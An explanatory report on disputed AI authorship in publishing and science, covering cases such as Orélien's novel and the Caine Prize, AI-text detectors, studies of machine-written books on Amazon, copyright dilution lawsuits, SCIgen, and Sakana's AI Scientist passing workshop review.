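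Publishers have a legal reason to act on the mere suspicion that a book was machine-written. As KERA reports, the US Copyright Office concluded in 2025 that AI-generated material qualifies for copyright only if a person contributed enough of the expression, and that writing prompts doesn't meet that standard. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to the rule that a copyrighted work needs a human author. A publisher that pays millions for a largely machine-written novel might be unable to stop others from copying it. The risk is smaller in Britain. According to Wall, the law there protects computer-generated works but grants no right to be named as their author.

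### *C'était ça ou mourir*

*C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was either that or dying"), a novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien, was one of the successes of the French autumn publishing season. In September 2026 an anonymous account on X accused him of writing nearly all of it with AI. Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C'était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026) reports that an analysis with Pangram then supported the accusation. The program's maker had no doubt that the text contained machine writing, but acknowledged that a statistical result carries some uncertainty.

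The Académie Goncourt, which awards France's best-known literary prize, removed the novel from its first list of sixteen on 25 September. It said the book was "in all likelihood" very largely the product of AI. By then Boréal, the novel's Quebec publisher, had suspended promotion of the book, according to Boursorama's *Thélyson Orélien sorti de la sélection du Goncourt* (2026).

Orélien also admits copying passages in two earlier works, a short story from 2012 and an opinion piece from 2013, according to *Quebec publisher keeps Thélyson Orélien novel on sale* (2026), a news item from Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing software. The academy's president, Philippe Claudel, cited both the plagiarism and the agreement among all the detectors in RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026). That agreement is weaker evidence if the detectors make the same errors.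 The plagiarism makes Orélien's denial less credible, but it happened a decade before chatbots and is not evidence that he used one.

With Boréal's help, Orélien began to compile a record of how he had written the manuscript. Glorieux (2026) reports in *Quebec author abandons effort to document novel’s origins amid AI allegations* that Orélien gave up in mid-October. Renaud Roussel, Boréal's co-director, said the company would have preferred to give definitive answers. Boréal continued to sell the book.

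Within a week Boréal had ended its relationship with him. According to Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author* (2026), it did so because an external analysis had found AI-related markers in the metadata of certain files. Metadata is information that software stores in a file alongside the text, such as the creation date, the program's name and the total editing time. Text pasted from another program can also bring hidden formatting codes into the file.

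Such a marker is evidence that an AI program handled a file or part of its text, but it doesn't show whether the program wrote a chapter, corrected the spelling or translated a note. AI may also have been used on a file without a marker, because copying the text into a new document can remove it. Boréal accordingly said that it could not establish exactly how AI had been used, and that there might never be a definitive answer.

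Some coverage went further. Chauvin (2026), in *Affaire Thélyson Orélien*, refers to a "formal confirmation" that Orélien used AI in the novel, and Jonniaux (2026), in *Scandale Thélyson Orélien*, says the publisher announced that he did. The German publisher Rowohlt cancelled its planned spring 2027 edition because of undisclosed AI use, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026).

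### *Wild Horse Country*

Kathryn O'Connor Mertens had far more to show for her work than Orélien, but her agent still withdrew her first novel, a love story set at a sanctuary for wild horses in Nevada. In November 2026 a British publisher scanned the manuscript with Pangram, and the result suggested it might be AI-generated. Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026) reports that the deals now being cancelled include a two-book contract with Ullstein in Germany and offers from the Netherlands and Italy.

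The agent, Sara O'Keefe, explained the withdrawal in a letter to colleagues, which the publishing commentator Kathleen Schmidt has reposted. O'Keefe wrote that she had asked Mertens about AI when she took her on, and that Mertens had "categorically" denied using it. Mertens had since shown her eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans, but O'Keefe still saw "a significant question-mark" over the novel. Mertens maintains that she wrote the book herself (The Bookseller, *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*) and is taking legal advice.

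Schmidt asks why Pangram flagged the manuscript when two other detectors did not. Pangram may have produced one of its rare false positives, or the other two may have missed machine-written text. Nobody can tell which happened without knowing what the other two detectors were and how often each detector fails.

Eleven drafts are good evidence that somebody worked on the book for a long time, but they don't show where each new sentence came from. A writer can paste in a chatbot's version of a chapter and save it as a new draft, and a chatbot can turn a finished text into plausible earlier drafts. The notebook is better evidence that Mertens devised the plot than that she wrote the prose, since a person can plan a story by hand and have a machine write it.

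An online word processor's version history is harder to fake. It shows sentences appearing and changing over weeks, while pasted text appears all at once. But a large paste by itself doesn't prove that a machine wrote the text, because many people write in one program and assemble the book in another.

Scanning all eleven drafts would be more informative than scanning only the last. If the detector flagged the eighth draft but none of the first seven, Mertens could be asked what she did between the seventh and the eighth. If it flagged a draft she could date to before chatbots existed, the detector would be wrong.

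### The Caine and Commonwealth prizes

A short story leaves less evidence of how it was written than a novel does. The 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing went to "The Blue Fighter", by the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza. In October the journalist Vauhini Vara argued in *The Atlantic* that Kundizeza had probably written it with AI. Literary Hub's *Is It or Isn't It?* (2026) reports that an editor at the magazine put the story into the AI detector Pangram, which flagged almost all of it as AI-generated. Vara also read the story closely, and the magazine ran every previous winning story and other work by Kundizeza through Pangram, which labelled them all fully human.

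These checks strengthen the accusation. If Pangram were mistaking African literary English for machine writing, it would probably have flagged some of the earlier winners, and if it were mistaking Kundizeza's usual style for machine writing, it would probably have flagged his other work. But Pangram could still be wrong about this one story, and the checks don't show whether a chatbot drafted the story or only polished it.

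Kundizeza denies using AI. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the prize's board of trustees, told Vara that she wanted "proof that does not come from a machine" and would presume that he was honest. In practice, that proof would have to be an admission, a witness or the author's own files. Wakatama's rule protects an honest writer from a detector's mistake, but a dishonest one can avoid being caught by saying nothing and deleting a chat history. The Goncourt academy, by contrast, acted on a probability.

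In May, the Commonwealth Short Story Prize faced an accusation that it had gone to a machine-written story. Sigrid Rausing of the magazine *Granta* said that the judges might have given a prize to "an instance of AI plagiarism", but that nobody yet knew, according to Global Voices (2026). Literary Hub still called it an accusation in October.

Several people involved in these disputes see racial prejudice in them. Falade objects to what he calls "a troubling assumption" that a Black writer's successful work cannot be his own. Kalache (2026), in *Monde du livre*, makes a similar argument about Orélien, and accuses literary institutions of shifting the blame for their own failures onto him. The test of earlier Caine winners is some evidence against bias in the detector, but not against bias in whose work people choose to check. But the InSneider reports that some insiders had early suspicions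 about Falade's manuscript, which publishers may have dismissed because they put any oddities in the English down to his being from overseas.

### Deception, disclosure and suspicion

People who object to machine-written fiction mostly object to its origin. The publishing expert Jane Friedman told KERA that creators regard making language as sacred, and that a machine does it with "no human intent behind it". This objection applies even if the prose is good. The Fnac jury presumably thought Orélien's novel was good when it awarded it the prize for best novel, but would still have been misled if a chatbot wrote it. It is less clear how many ordinary readers feel misled. Boréal told Glorieux that sales had slowed since the controversy, while the largest bookshop chain in Quebec had seen no significant change.

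If the wrong is the deception, an author who discloses using AI does nothing wrong. Stoffel (2026) wrote a comic memoir with AI and says so openly. The book won a Benjamin Franklin Award, a prize for independent publishers. The novelist Lincoln Michel, quoted in The Week, also points to published books whose authors disclosed their use of AI and used it thoughtfully. People disagree about what needs disclosing. One man interviewed by Global Voices would accept AI for spelling and grammar, and for outlines and research if the author declares it. He objects to asking a chatbot for ideas because that gives it authority over the creative process.

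Authors have little incentive to disclose AI use when disclosure can ruin a book. Coral Hart, who self-publishes AI-written novels in bulk, advises other writers not to disclose it. Wall fears that general distrust leads writers to hide their AI use even more, and wants publishers to tell readers about it routinely.

Rachel Noorda, who studies the book industry, told Publishers Weekly that accusations are very hard to prove and will inevitably hit authors who did not use AI, and she asks how those authors are supposed to show that their writing is human. H. M. Wolfe's *Daggermouth*, which Holloway of the Alliance of Independent Authors calls the year's highest-profile independent bestseller, has also drawn accusations of AI use, which its publisher denies. Michel expects less visible harm to newcomers, because editors who can no longer trust unsolicited work may rely more on writers they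 already know.

### What authors have to declare or prove

French publishing relied on trust in the author (RTL, *Tout repose sur la confiance avec l'auteur*, 2026), and English-language publishing has mostly done the same. After *Shy Girl*, Publishers Weekly asked the five largest American publishers about their practices, and only Penguin Random House replied. Its contracts require "original" work, and it has trained its editors to agree limits on AI use with each author. In its guidance for authors, Hachette says that it uses AI for "operational" but not "creative" tasks and admits that the line between them can be hard to draw.

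Agents ask more directly. O'Keefe asks about AI in her first call with an author, and her agency's contract prohibits its use. Falade's agents also relied on his word. Neither precaution prevented a crisis, partly because a general question about "using AI" doesn't specify which uses count. Separate questions about research, plotting, drafting, editing and translation would be clearer. Publishers would also have to ask who else had worked on the text, and with what tools, to cover what Ballard says happened.

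In *Literary agents need a united approach on AI detection*, the literary scout Kelly Farber calls on agents to agree on a common policy because the industry's "witch hunts" are multiplying. Friedman expects each publisher to find its own way of combining software, human judgement and a closer relationship with the author. In Britain, the Society of Authors has introduced a logo that identifies books as "human authored", although the logo is only as reliable as the declaration behind it.

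Plagiarism Today advises writers to prepare their defence by working in software that saves a document's history, keeping notes and research, backing everything up and declaring even minor AI use. This gives honest authors evidence, but Mertens's case suggests it may not be enough once a publisher has a detector result.

Illustrators face similar demands. In November 2026 Tor withdrew the cover of a novel by Ilona Andrews after confirming that it contained AI-generated art, which both the author's and the artist's contracts banned. Entangled Text's *Tor pulls Ilona Andrews cover after finding generative AI* (2026) reports that two artists had warned about the art on Instagram. Andrews plans to request the project files for all commissioned art.

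## Machine-written novels in Amazon's self-publishing market

A self-published novel can go on sale, as *Shy Girl* first did, without an agent, editor or prize jury questioning its author. In 2025, self-published books made up about 84% of the 4.17 million titles registered with an ISBN in the United States, and most of them come out through Kindle Direct Publishing, Amazon's self-publishing service. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, published in July 2026, reports how much machine text this market contains and how authors' earnings have changed. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, who had run the contest between writers and fine-tuned models, wrote it with Xinyue Liu.

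### What the scan found

The researchers started with self-published genre fiction released as e-books between January 2023 and March 2026. They dropped titles with almost no sales, drew a random sample of 15,000, and kept the 14,419 with usable sales data. About 60% were romances of some kind. One of the five largest publishers supplied daily sales figures up to June 2026.

Each book's score is the share of text windows in the full book that Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged as machine-written. The table covers each book's pre-orders and first 90 days on sale.

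| Detected AI text | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

On average, a book in the last row earned about half as much as a book in the first. None of the 14,419 books came with a notice to readers about whether it contained AI text. Raising the cutoff from 25% to 50% leaves 15.0% of titles and 7.1% of revenue in the last row. Some of these books may be human drafts that a chatbot reworked.

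Books with more than 25% AI text accounted for almost none of the sample's sales in early 2023 and about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. The most successful of these books brought in $643,000 from 80,431 copies in its first year, before Amazon took its commission, and eight titles under one author name brought in $1.7 million. These sales fit the earlier finding that general readers often like machine prose when they don't know its source.

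AI use was also associated with publishing more. Of the 385 author names that released further books of this kind after their first, 287 increased their monthly output. The most productive quarter published 60.5% of those further books.

### The dilution argument

*Market dilution* is the loss to existing works when many cheap substitutes, even poor ones, enter the same market. Suppose 100 novels earn $1,000 each, and then 100 machine-written novels are added that earn $200 each. If readers spend no more in total than before, the original novels' earnings drop to $800 each. But if the new books attract new spending, the original novels still earn $1,000 each, even though the average over all 200 falls to $600. A falling market average therefore doesn't show that human authors lost income.

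Across the whole market, the study found that the number of sampled titles selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold. Revenue per selling title therefore fell by 54%. *What the Viral Study of AI in Self-Published Amazon Books*, Holloway's summary for independent authors, misreports these multiples as increases of almost 20% and less than 10%.

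But even the correct multiples are misleading, because the sample contains no books from before 2023. The number of quarters whose releases could sell therefore rises from one in the first quarter to thirteen in the last. Suppose 100 novels come out every quarter, and each earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $100 in every later one. By the thirteenth quarter, 1,300 titles are selling and quarterly revenue has risen from $100,000 to $220,000. The number of titles has grown 13-fold and revenue only 2.2-fold, although nothing about the market has changed.

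To compare books released in different years more fairly, the researchers also counted only revenue from pre-orders and the first 90 days after release. Revenue per selling book rose in 2024 but by 2025 had fallen below its 2023 level. Among books with no AI text, it fell in seven of eight genres. This decline is the best evidence for dilution, since low-earning machine-written books cannot lower an average that excludes them.

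The exception was fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where books with no AI text earned 35% more in 2025 than in 2023. AI text reached this genre last and was least common there, and the researchers argue that a general slump would have reduced its earnings too. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on one genre, which may have become more popular for other reasons.

The group of authors who don't use AI also changes over time. If successful authors start using chatbots, their books leave the group and its average falls, even if nobody has lost sales. Tracking the earnings of individual authors who never adopted AI would separate this effect from the effect of competition.

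The researchers found further signs of competition in genres where more titles belong to Kindle Unlimited, a subscription that lets readers borrow books for a monthly fee. Books with no AI text had a larger share of sales than books with more than 25% AI text, but this lead was 8.5 percentage points smaller in those genres. They also report that AI-heavy books took a growing share of "Top-25" places, which are rankings within the sample, not on Amazon's bestseller lists.

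All these comparisons are observational, as the researchers acknowledge, and they all depend on Pangram. If a producer disguises machine text well enough, the book is counted as having no AI text. One person publishing under twenty pen names also counts as twenty authors, so output and earnings are probably more concentrated than the study reports.

### Phrases shared with other books

The researchers then compared the wording of the highest-earning books with that of existing ones. They counted an expression as rare if it had at least five words, occurred in no more than five volumes in Google Books, and never occurred in a web collection of 4.7 trillion word pieces. One such expression was "The question circled his mind like a vulture". For each book they computed

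coverage = 100 × (words inside at least one rare expression) / (all words in the book)

Average coverage was 41.6% for the 200 top-earning books with more than 25% AI text, 37.2% for the 200 top-earning books with none, and 19.1% for 200 novels that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes. The averages for the top 50 earners in each self-published group were 45.0% and 37.7%.

Within the AI group, coverage rose by 7.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in revenue. The researchers found no clear rise among the other bestsellers, but the difference between the two trends could be due to chance (p = 0.063).

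They describe the pattern as consistent with recombining distinctive language from existing books, but their measure cannot show that a novel copied any particular title. Most of the overlap seems to be typical of the genre, since bestsellers with no AI text have nearly as much. Google Books may also include other recent machine-written novels, in which case two books by the same chatbot could match simply because it often uses the same phrases. Searching only volumes published before 2022 would avoid this problem.

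### A wider survey of Amazon

*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) covers e-books of all kinds, including non-fiction. Its count of new English-language titles, based on Amazon's search results, rose from about 100,000 a month in 2022 to over 300,000 in late 2025. Travel books increased most, with 9.1 times as many releases in the busiest month of 2025 as in the busiest month of 2022.

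They also ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books through Pangram. The share with detected AI text was close to zero until 2022, then rose to 30% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and over 60% during 2025. As a check, they calculated what the share would be if AI accounted for all the growth since 2022:

implied AI share = (releases now − releases in 2022) / releases now

The increase from 100,000 releases in 2022 to 300,000 now makes up 67% of current releases, close to what Pangram found. This comparison depends on the release counts, which Amazon disputes. According to FlowingData, the company said its internal figures do not show this much growth but would not release them.

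The AI shares are much higher than in the fiction study, partly because Reimers and Waldfogel include non-fiction and books that hardly sell. They also count a book as AI unless its preview is fully human.

Both studies find that AI books attract fewer readers. Among books in the same category and month, those with AI text received an estimated 61% fewer ratings. Most of the gap seems to arise because inexperienced and less successful authors are more likely to use AI. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, just over a third of the gap remained. They also found that more successful authors were using AI by 2025, so the mix of authors in the fiction study may have changed over time.

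The two studies differ most on harm to human authors. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number of human-written books and the attention they received stayed stable, and that authors who were active before chatbots now publish more. An author can publish more and still earn less, so higher output doesn't rule out dilution. But stable readership is harder to reconcile with falling revenue per book. The studies may disagree because they cover different kinds of books, or because one measures ratings and the other measures revenue.

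Readers seem to gain a little from the extra choice. Economists measure this gain as *consumer surplus*, the value buyers get beyond the price they pay. In the January 2026 version of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel projected that AI could eventually raise consumer surplus by a quarter to a half. In May they estimated the actual gain for 2025 at about 7%, and in their current summary they describe it as modest, without giving a figure.

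### Coral Hart

Before using AI, a South African romance writer with the pseudonym Coral Hart published 10 to 12 books a year under five pen names, in addition to ghostwriting, according to *The New Fabio Is Claude* (2026), an article in *The New York Times*. In 2025, with AI, she published more than 200.

She described her method in an interview carried by The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026). She decides on the concept, style, characters and chapter outlines, and her system then drafts the whole book in one run. She uses ChatGPT for dialogue, Claude for story structure and Grok for sex scenes. Further AI passes check for dropped plot threads and characters whose eyes change colour. A human proofreader then rewrites some passages and removes "AI tells", which could make the books harder to identify as machine-written.

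Hart published 371 titles between February 2025 and October 2026. The earlier figure of more than 200 covers only 2025, which leaves up to 170 for the first ten months of 2026, so her pace has stayed roughly the same. In *Author Says the Hundreds of Full-Length Romance Novels She Publishes Every Year*, Wilkins (2026) calculates that she published one book every 1.75 days.

Her sales figures are harder to reconcile. Gizmodo's *For Some Reason, Someone Who Generates AI Slop Books Has Unmasked Herself* repeats the February total of about 50,000 copies, or roughly 250 per novel. In October she estimated that she had sold more than a million books in digital, print and audio formats and earned over $1 million in 2026. Sales may have risen sharply, or the later total may include her older books or count sales differently.

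Hart also has a reason to advertise success, because she sells training in her method and is about to launch software for AI authors. Reports of her student numbers range from several hundred in The Straits Times to more than 1,600 in The A.V. Club's *Generative AI is doing a number on the romance novel market*.

### Amazon's disclosure rule

Hart says she mentions AI only when a sales platform requires it. Amazon has required disclosure since 6 September 2023, as The Bookseller reported. But authors only have to tell Amazon, which doesn't pass the information on to buyers.

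Amazon's *Content Guidelines* require authors to declare text as AI-generated if an AI tool created it, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". If the author wrote the text and used AI to edit it or suggest ideas, it counts as AI-assisted and needs no declaration. Pangram's scores cannot reliably distinguish AI-generated from AI-assisted text, so the fiction study doesn't show how many authors broke the rule.

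Amazon also limits how fast people can publish. It capped uploads at three books a day in 2023 and cut the limit to two titles per format a week in September 2026 (Holloway, 2026, *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit*). Hart averages four books a week, so the new limit would halve her output if she published everything through one account.

Without labels, buyers have to rely on previews and reviews, and few critical reviewers mention AI authorship. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers, all non-fiction. A language model flagged 38 of the reviews (4.4%) as alleging AI authorship. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI and below 6% in each of the other seven categories.

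Some accusations were based on good evidence, such as an author who seemed not to exist or photographs of the wrong plants. Others were certainly wrong, including two against books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT was released. Some reviewers now seem to use "AI-generated" as a general insult for dull writing.

Suspicion had no visible effect on a book's bestseller rank. The median was 5.5 for books with flagged reviews and 7.0 for the others. However, Dibia sampled only bestsellers and would have missed any book that such reviews had driven off the list. Readers of novels may also react differently from people who want advice on gardening or computer exams.

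### Why the lawsuits are about training

US copyright protects an author's expression, such as the wording of a novel, but not a style. A publisher may sell a new book that sounds like Neil Gaiman, provided it doesn't copy protected material from his books. Gaiman has a claim if a model reproduces pages of *Coraline*, but not if it only imitates how he builds sentences.

Authors therefore sue over an earlier step, the copying of their books to train the models. AI companies answer that this is *fair use*, an exception that allows some copying without permission. To decide, courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much was copied, and the effect on the work's market. Under the dilution theory, competition from many machine-written books counts as a market effect even if none of them copies a sentence. This competition can weigh against treating the training copies as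 fair use, although it is not itself an infringement.

The leading decision on this theory is *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Thirteen authors accused Meta of downloading their books from illicit sources and using them to train Llama. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta without a trial on 25 June 2025. Legal Newsline reports that he found that Llama could reproduce only small snippets of the books, and that the authors were not entitled to a market for selling their work as training data.

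Chhabria called dilution the "potentially winning argument", but the authors had barely raised it. Meta had data showing no effect on the authors' sales, according to Mass Law Blog, while the authors relied mainly on press reports about AI novels on Amazon. Chhabria thought machine-written books might not hurt well-known authors but could "prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed", Publishers Weekly reports. He expected authors with better evidence of market harm to win often.

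Another judge in the same district had just ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was also fair use there. Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, explains that Chhabria rejected the comparison between training a model and teaching students to write, which had helped Anthropic in that case. The US Copyright Office had endorsed the dilution theory in a May 2025 report. But it also said that some uses of books for training may be fair and others not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026).

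### Would the new evidence be enough?

Chhabria wanted to know whether machine-written and human-written books compete in the same markets, and how this affects sales. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* answers the first question clearly and the second tentatively. It would still leave gaps in a case like *Kadrey*, because the plaintiffs there were mostly famous novelists, while the study covers self-published authors, who are closer to Chhabria's "next Agatha Christie".

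Many of the books that lost revenue are probably also too new or too obscure for the models to have trained on them. The researchers note that copyright offers no remedy for competition with a book that nobody copied. A plaintiff would have to connect the increase in machine-written novels to a particular company's copying. Pangram's results don't show which chatbot produced a novel, or whether a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books could also have written it.

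Critics object to the market dilution theory itself. Mass Law Blog finds no basis for it in the copyright statute or earlier cases. R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026) objects that competition is not infringement. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, warns that a rule made for AI would extend beyond AI and could restrict learning, research and creative reuse. Lawfare adds that courts should not presume harm, because new media have sometimes enlarged the market for older works.

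Supporters reply that copyright exists to give people a reason to write, and that a flood of substitutes removes that reason. The Authors Guild quotes Chhabria, who said "that can't be right" in response to the claim that dilution is legally irrelevant. The main disagreement is whether the law should count only losses from books that replace a particular copied work, or also losses from books that compete with it.

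More recently, on 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit rejected an AI company's fair use defence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, but the ruling does not settle this question. Ross had used Thomson Reuters' legal material to build a rival research tool, which competes more directly with the original than a novel does with others in a similar genre. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, considers the reasoning a threat to chatbot companies, though he writes for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners.

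The next important ruling may come in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling the combined copyright cases against OpenAI. The defendants have asked him to rule for them without a trial. Kang counts 55 outside parties that have filed arguments, in addition to her own organisation, the Authors Alliance. In its filing, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that companies already pay for training data, so unlicensed copying deprives authors of real income. Stein could use this argument to find market harm without accepting the dilution theory. He appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

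## Generated papers sent to scientific reviewers

Unlike a novel, a scientific paper has to report work that somebody did. A program can imitate the style of a paper without doing the work, or it can run experiments and describe them. Reviewers have received both kinds, beginning in 2005 with computer science papers that were complete nonsense.

### How SCIgen writes

Jeremy Stribling, Max Krohn and Dan Aguayo, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote the program SCIgen to embarrass conferences that would accept almost anything for a fee. SCIgen does not use a neural network. MIT News' *How three MIT students fooled the world of scientific journals* traces it to a generator of school essays at SparkNotes, a study site that Krohn co-founded and whose paraphrases of Shakespeare later became training data.

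SCIgen uses a *context-free grammar*, a set of rules for replacing placeholders with text. The rules below are simplified versions of SCIgen rules quoted in Nguyen and Labbé's *Detecting Automatically Generated Sentences with Grammatical Structure Similarity*. A vertical bar separates alternatives.

- PHRASE → a novel SYSTEM for the ACTION THING
- SYSTEM → algorithm | framework | heuristic
- ACTION → analysis of | refinement of | typical unification of THING and
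- THING → compilers | telephony | virtual machines

The program starts with PHRASE and keeps replacing placeholders, choosing at random among the alternatives, until none are left:

1. a novel SYSTEM for the ACTION THING
2. a novel heuristic for the ACTION THING
3. a novel heuristic for the typical unification of THING and THING
4. a novel heuristic for the typical unification of telephony and THING
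5. a novel heuristic for the typical unification of telephony and compilers

These four rules give three choices for SYSTEM, five for ACTION (the third alternative has three versions) and three for THING, so they can produce 3 × 5 × 3 = 45 phrases, including one about the unification of compilers and compilers. "Context-free" means that the choice for each placeholder does not depend on the words around it, which is why the output is grammatical but meaningless. A language model, by contrast, bases each word on all the text so far.

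The full grammar generates whole papers, including meaningless graphs and citations. Science's *Hoax-detecting software spots fake papers* (2015) includes a sample with the phrase "amphibious approaches are particularly theoretical".

### Nonsense in conference proceedings

SCIgen's best-known paper, "Rooter", got into a conference in April 2005, but as a non-reviewed paper, so it didn't fool any reviewers. More seriously, Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist in Grenoble, found 85 SCIgen papers in the proceedings of 24 conferences held between 2008 and 2011, and then found more. In February 2014 the publishers Springer and IEEE said they were withdrawing over 120 papers. The final number of retractions was 122, according to Science.

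Springer confirmed that its proceedings had been peer reviewed, according to Scientific American's *Publishers Withdraw More than 120 Gibberish Science and Engineering Papers*. But one consultant told Science that anyone with a little English should be able to spot a SCIgen paper, so most likely nobody read these papers carefully.

Most of the papers were probably not pranks. Labbé told Science that academics and students had bought many of them to lengthen their publication lists. Others may have appeared under the names of people who knew nothing about them. One listed author said he first heard of the paper when the conference organisers contacted his university.

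Springer explained in *Update on SCIgen-generated papers in conference proceedings* (2014) that it had first planned only to delete the papers, but then marked them as retractions so that a notice would remain in the record. IEEE deleted its papers and gave no reason on their pages. A wider search, *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature*, later found 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers. Publishers had formally retracted 12 and silently removed 34, and were still distributing the other 197 without any warning. Some of the papers cited real articles in place of SCIgen's fake references, apparently to raise those articles' citation counts.

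SCIgen's text is easy for software to detect because the same sentence patterns keep recurring. Nguyen and Labbé ignore the words and compare the grammatical structure of two sentences, drawn as a tree:

similarity = 2 × (nodes the trees share) / (nodes in tree A + nodes in tree B)

Two SCIgen phrases, one about "scatter/gather I/O" and the other about "gigabit switches", have 19 nodes each and share 17, so their similarity is 34/38, or 0.89. Chatbots don't work from a fixed list of patterns, so comparing phrases this way would not detect their text.

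### Blind tests of abstracts

In late 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, Gao and colleagues tested whether medical researchers could recognise abstracts it had written. They took 50 real abstracts from five leading medical journals and had ChatGPT write a counterpart to each, given only the title and the journal. Four researchers from the team read 25 abstracts each, knowing that some were machine-generated. They correctly identified 68% of the generated abstracts and mistook 14% of the real ones for generated. Scientific American reported that a plagiarism checker gave the typical generated abstract a score of 100% for originality.

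ChatGPT had no data, so it invented every result. The results were plausible, though, and the abstracts reported roughly as many patients as the real studies had. Unlike SCIgen's prose, an abstract like this makes sense and could be true, but it still describes a study that never took place.

Wrongly accusing 14% of honest authors would be a serious problem for a journal. If equally accurate reviewers judged the publisher's 1,000 manuscripts from the earlier example, of which 50 were machine-written, about four out of five of their accusations would be false.

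Newer models are harder to recognise. Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence without consensus?*, had three chatbots each write an abstract from the text of each of 15 published urology studies. Eight urologists read these 45 abstracts and the 15 originals without knowing which was which. The table leaves out the 3% of answers that were "unsure".

| Author of the abstract | Judged to be AI-written |
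|---|---|
| Human | 37.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% |

The urologists labelled Claude's abstracts as AI barely more often than human ones. Across all three models, they labelled 49.3% of the machine abstracts as AI, about 12 percentage points more than the share of human abstracts they labelled that way. In the 2022 test, the gap was 54 points.

Better models explain only part of the difference. Hack and colleagues gave the chatbots the real findings and told them not to invent any, so reviewers could no longer look for dubious numbers and had to judge by the writing and the choice of details. The reviewers also came from a different field, and only one of the eight was a senior specialist. Confident reviewers were no more accurate than hesitant ones, and the eight agreed with one another no more than they would have by chance.

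Other groups of academics have done slightly better than chance. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such tests, includes one in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of machine-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones.

Reviewers did much better with research plans. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) had four physicists judge 32 one-page proposals, 24 of them written by chatbots from mid-2025. The physicists recognised 79% of the machine-written proposals and 72% of the human ones. To them, specific citations, a narrow and feasible scope, and insiders' jargon such as "blobs" suggested a human author. Most of these clues concern knowledge of the field more than style, and a better prompt could get a chatbot to include some of them.

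Two newer chatbots, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, correctly identified the origin of all 32 proposals. That is a big improvement on ChatGPT-4.0, which misjudged nearly half of 200 abstracts in *Can ChatGPT Recognize Its Own Writing in Scientific Abstracts?*, though 32 proposals from a single template are a small test. The newer chatbots also scored the machine-written proposals about 0.9 points higher than the human-written ones on a five-point scale, while the physicists scored the two groups the same. Liu and colleagues call this a pro-AI bias. The higher scores may also come from the scoring guide, which rewards clear phases, lists of tools and plans for handling risk. Chatbots readily supply all three, and a chatbot reviewer may apply the guide more literally than a physicist would.

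### The AI Scientist

None of the chatbots in these tests did any research. The AI Scientist, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with university researchers, runs its own experiments in machine learning, where a study can take place entirely on a computer. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe four phases:

1. **Ideas.** A language model proposes research questions and plans for experiments. It searches a database of papers and drops ideas that are too close to existing work.
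2. **Experiments.** The system writes several versions of the code and runs them. It tries to repair versions that crash and develops the most promising of the others. It first gets a basic version working, then tunes the settings, runs the main experiments, and finally removes or changes one component at a time to see what each contributes.
3. **Writing.** The system fills in a blank conference template from its notes and graphs, and searches the database for papers to cite.
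4. **Review.** Another program, the Automated Reviewer, scores the paper.

In 2025 the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop on disappointing results in deep learning at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading conference in the field. The conference's leaders, the workshop's organisers and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia had agreed to this. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were machine-generated, but not which ones. The team had promised to withdraw its papers whatever the reviewers decided.

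One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the average acceptance threshold and placed it in the top 45% of submissions. The other two papers fell below the threshold. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted the first paper if the team had not withdrawn it. But they never carried out the final check that follows the reviewers' scores, and Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that they could still have rejected it. The workshop never published the paper, although the title calls it a publication.

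The workshop was also less selective than the main conference, accepting 70% of submissions compared with 32%. People picked the most promising work at each stage, though they did not edit the papers. Lu and colleagues reply that without this selection the system would still have produced the same papers, along with others, at a higher total cost. That is true, but someone would then have had to find the good ones, and the experiment doesn't show how often unselected papers would pass review.

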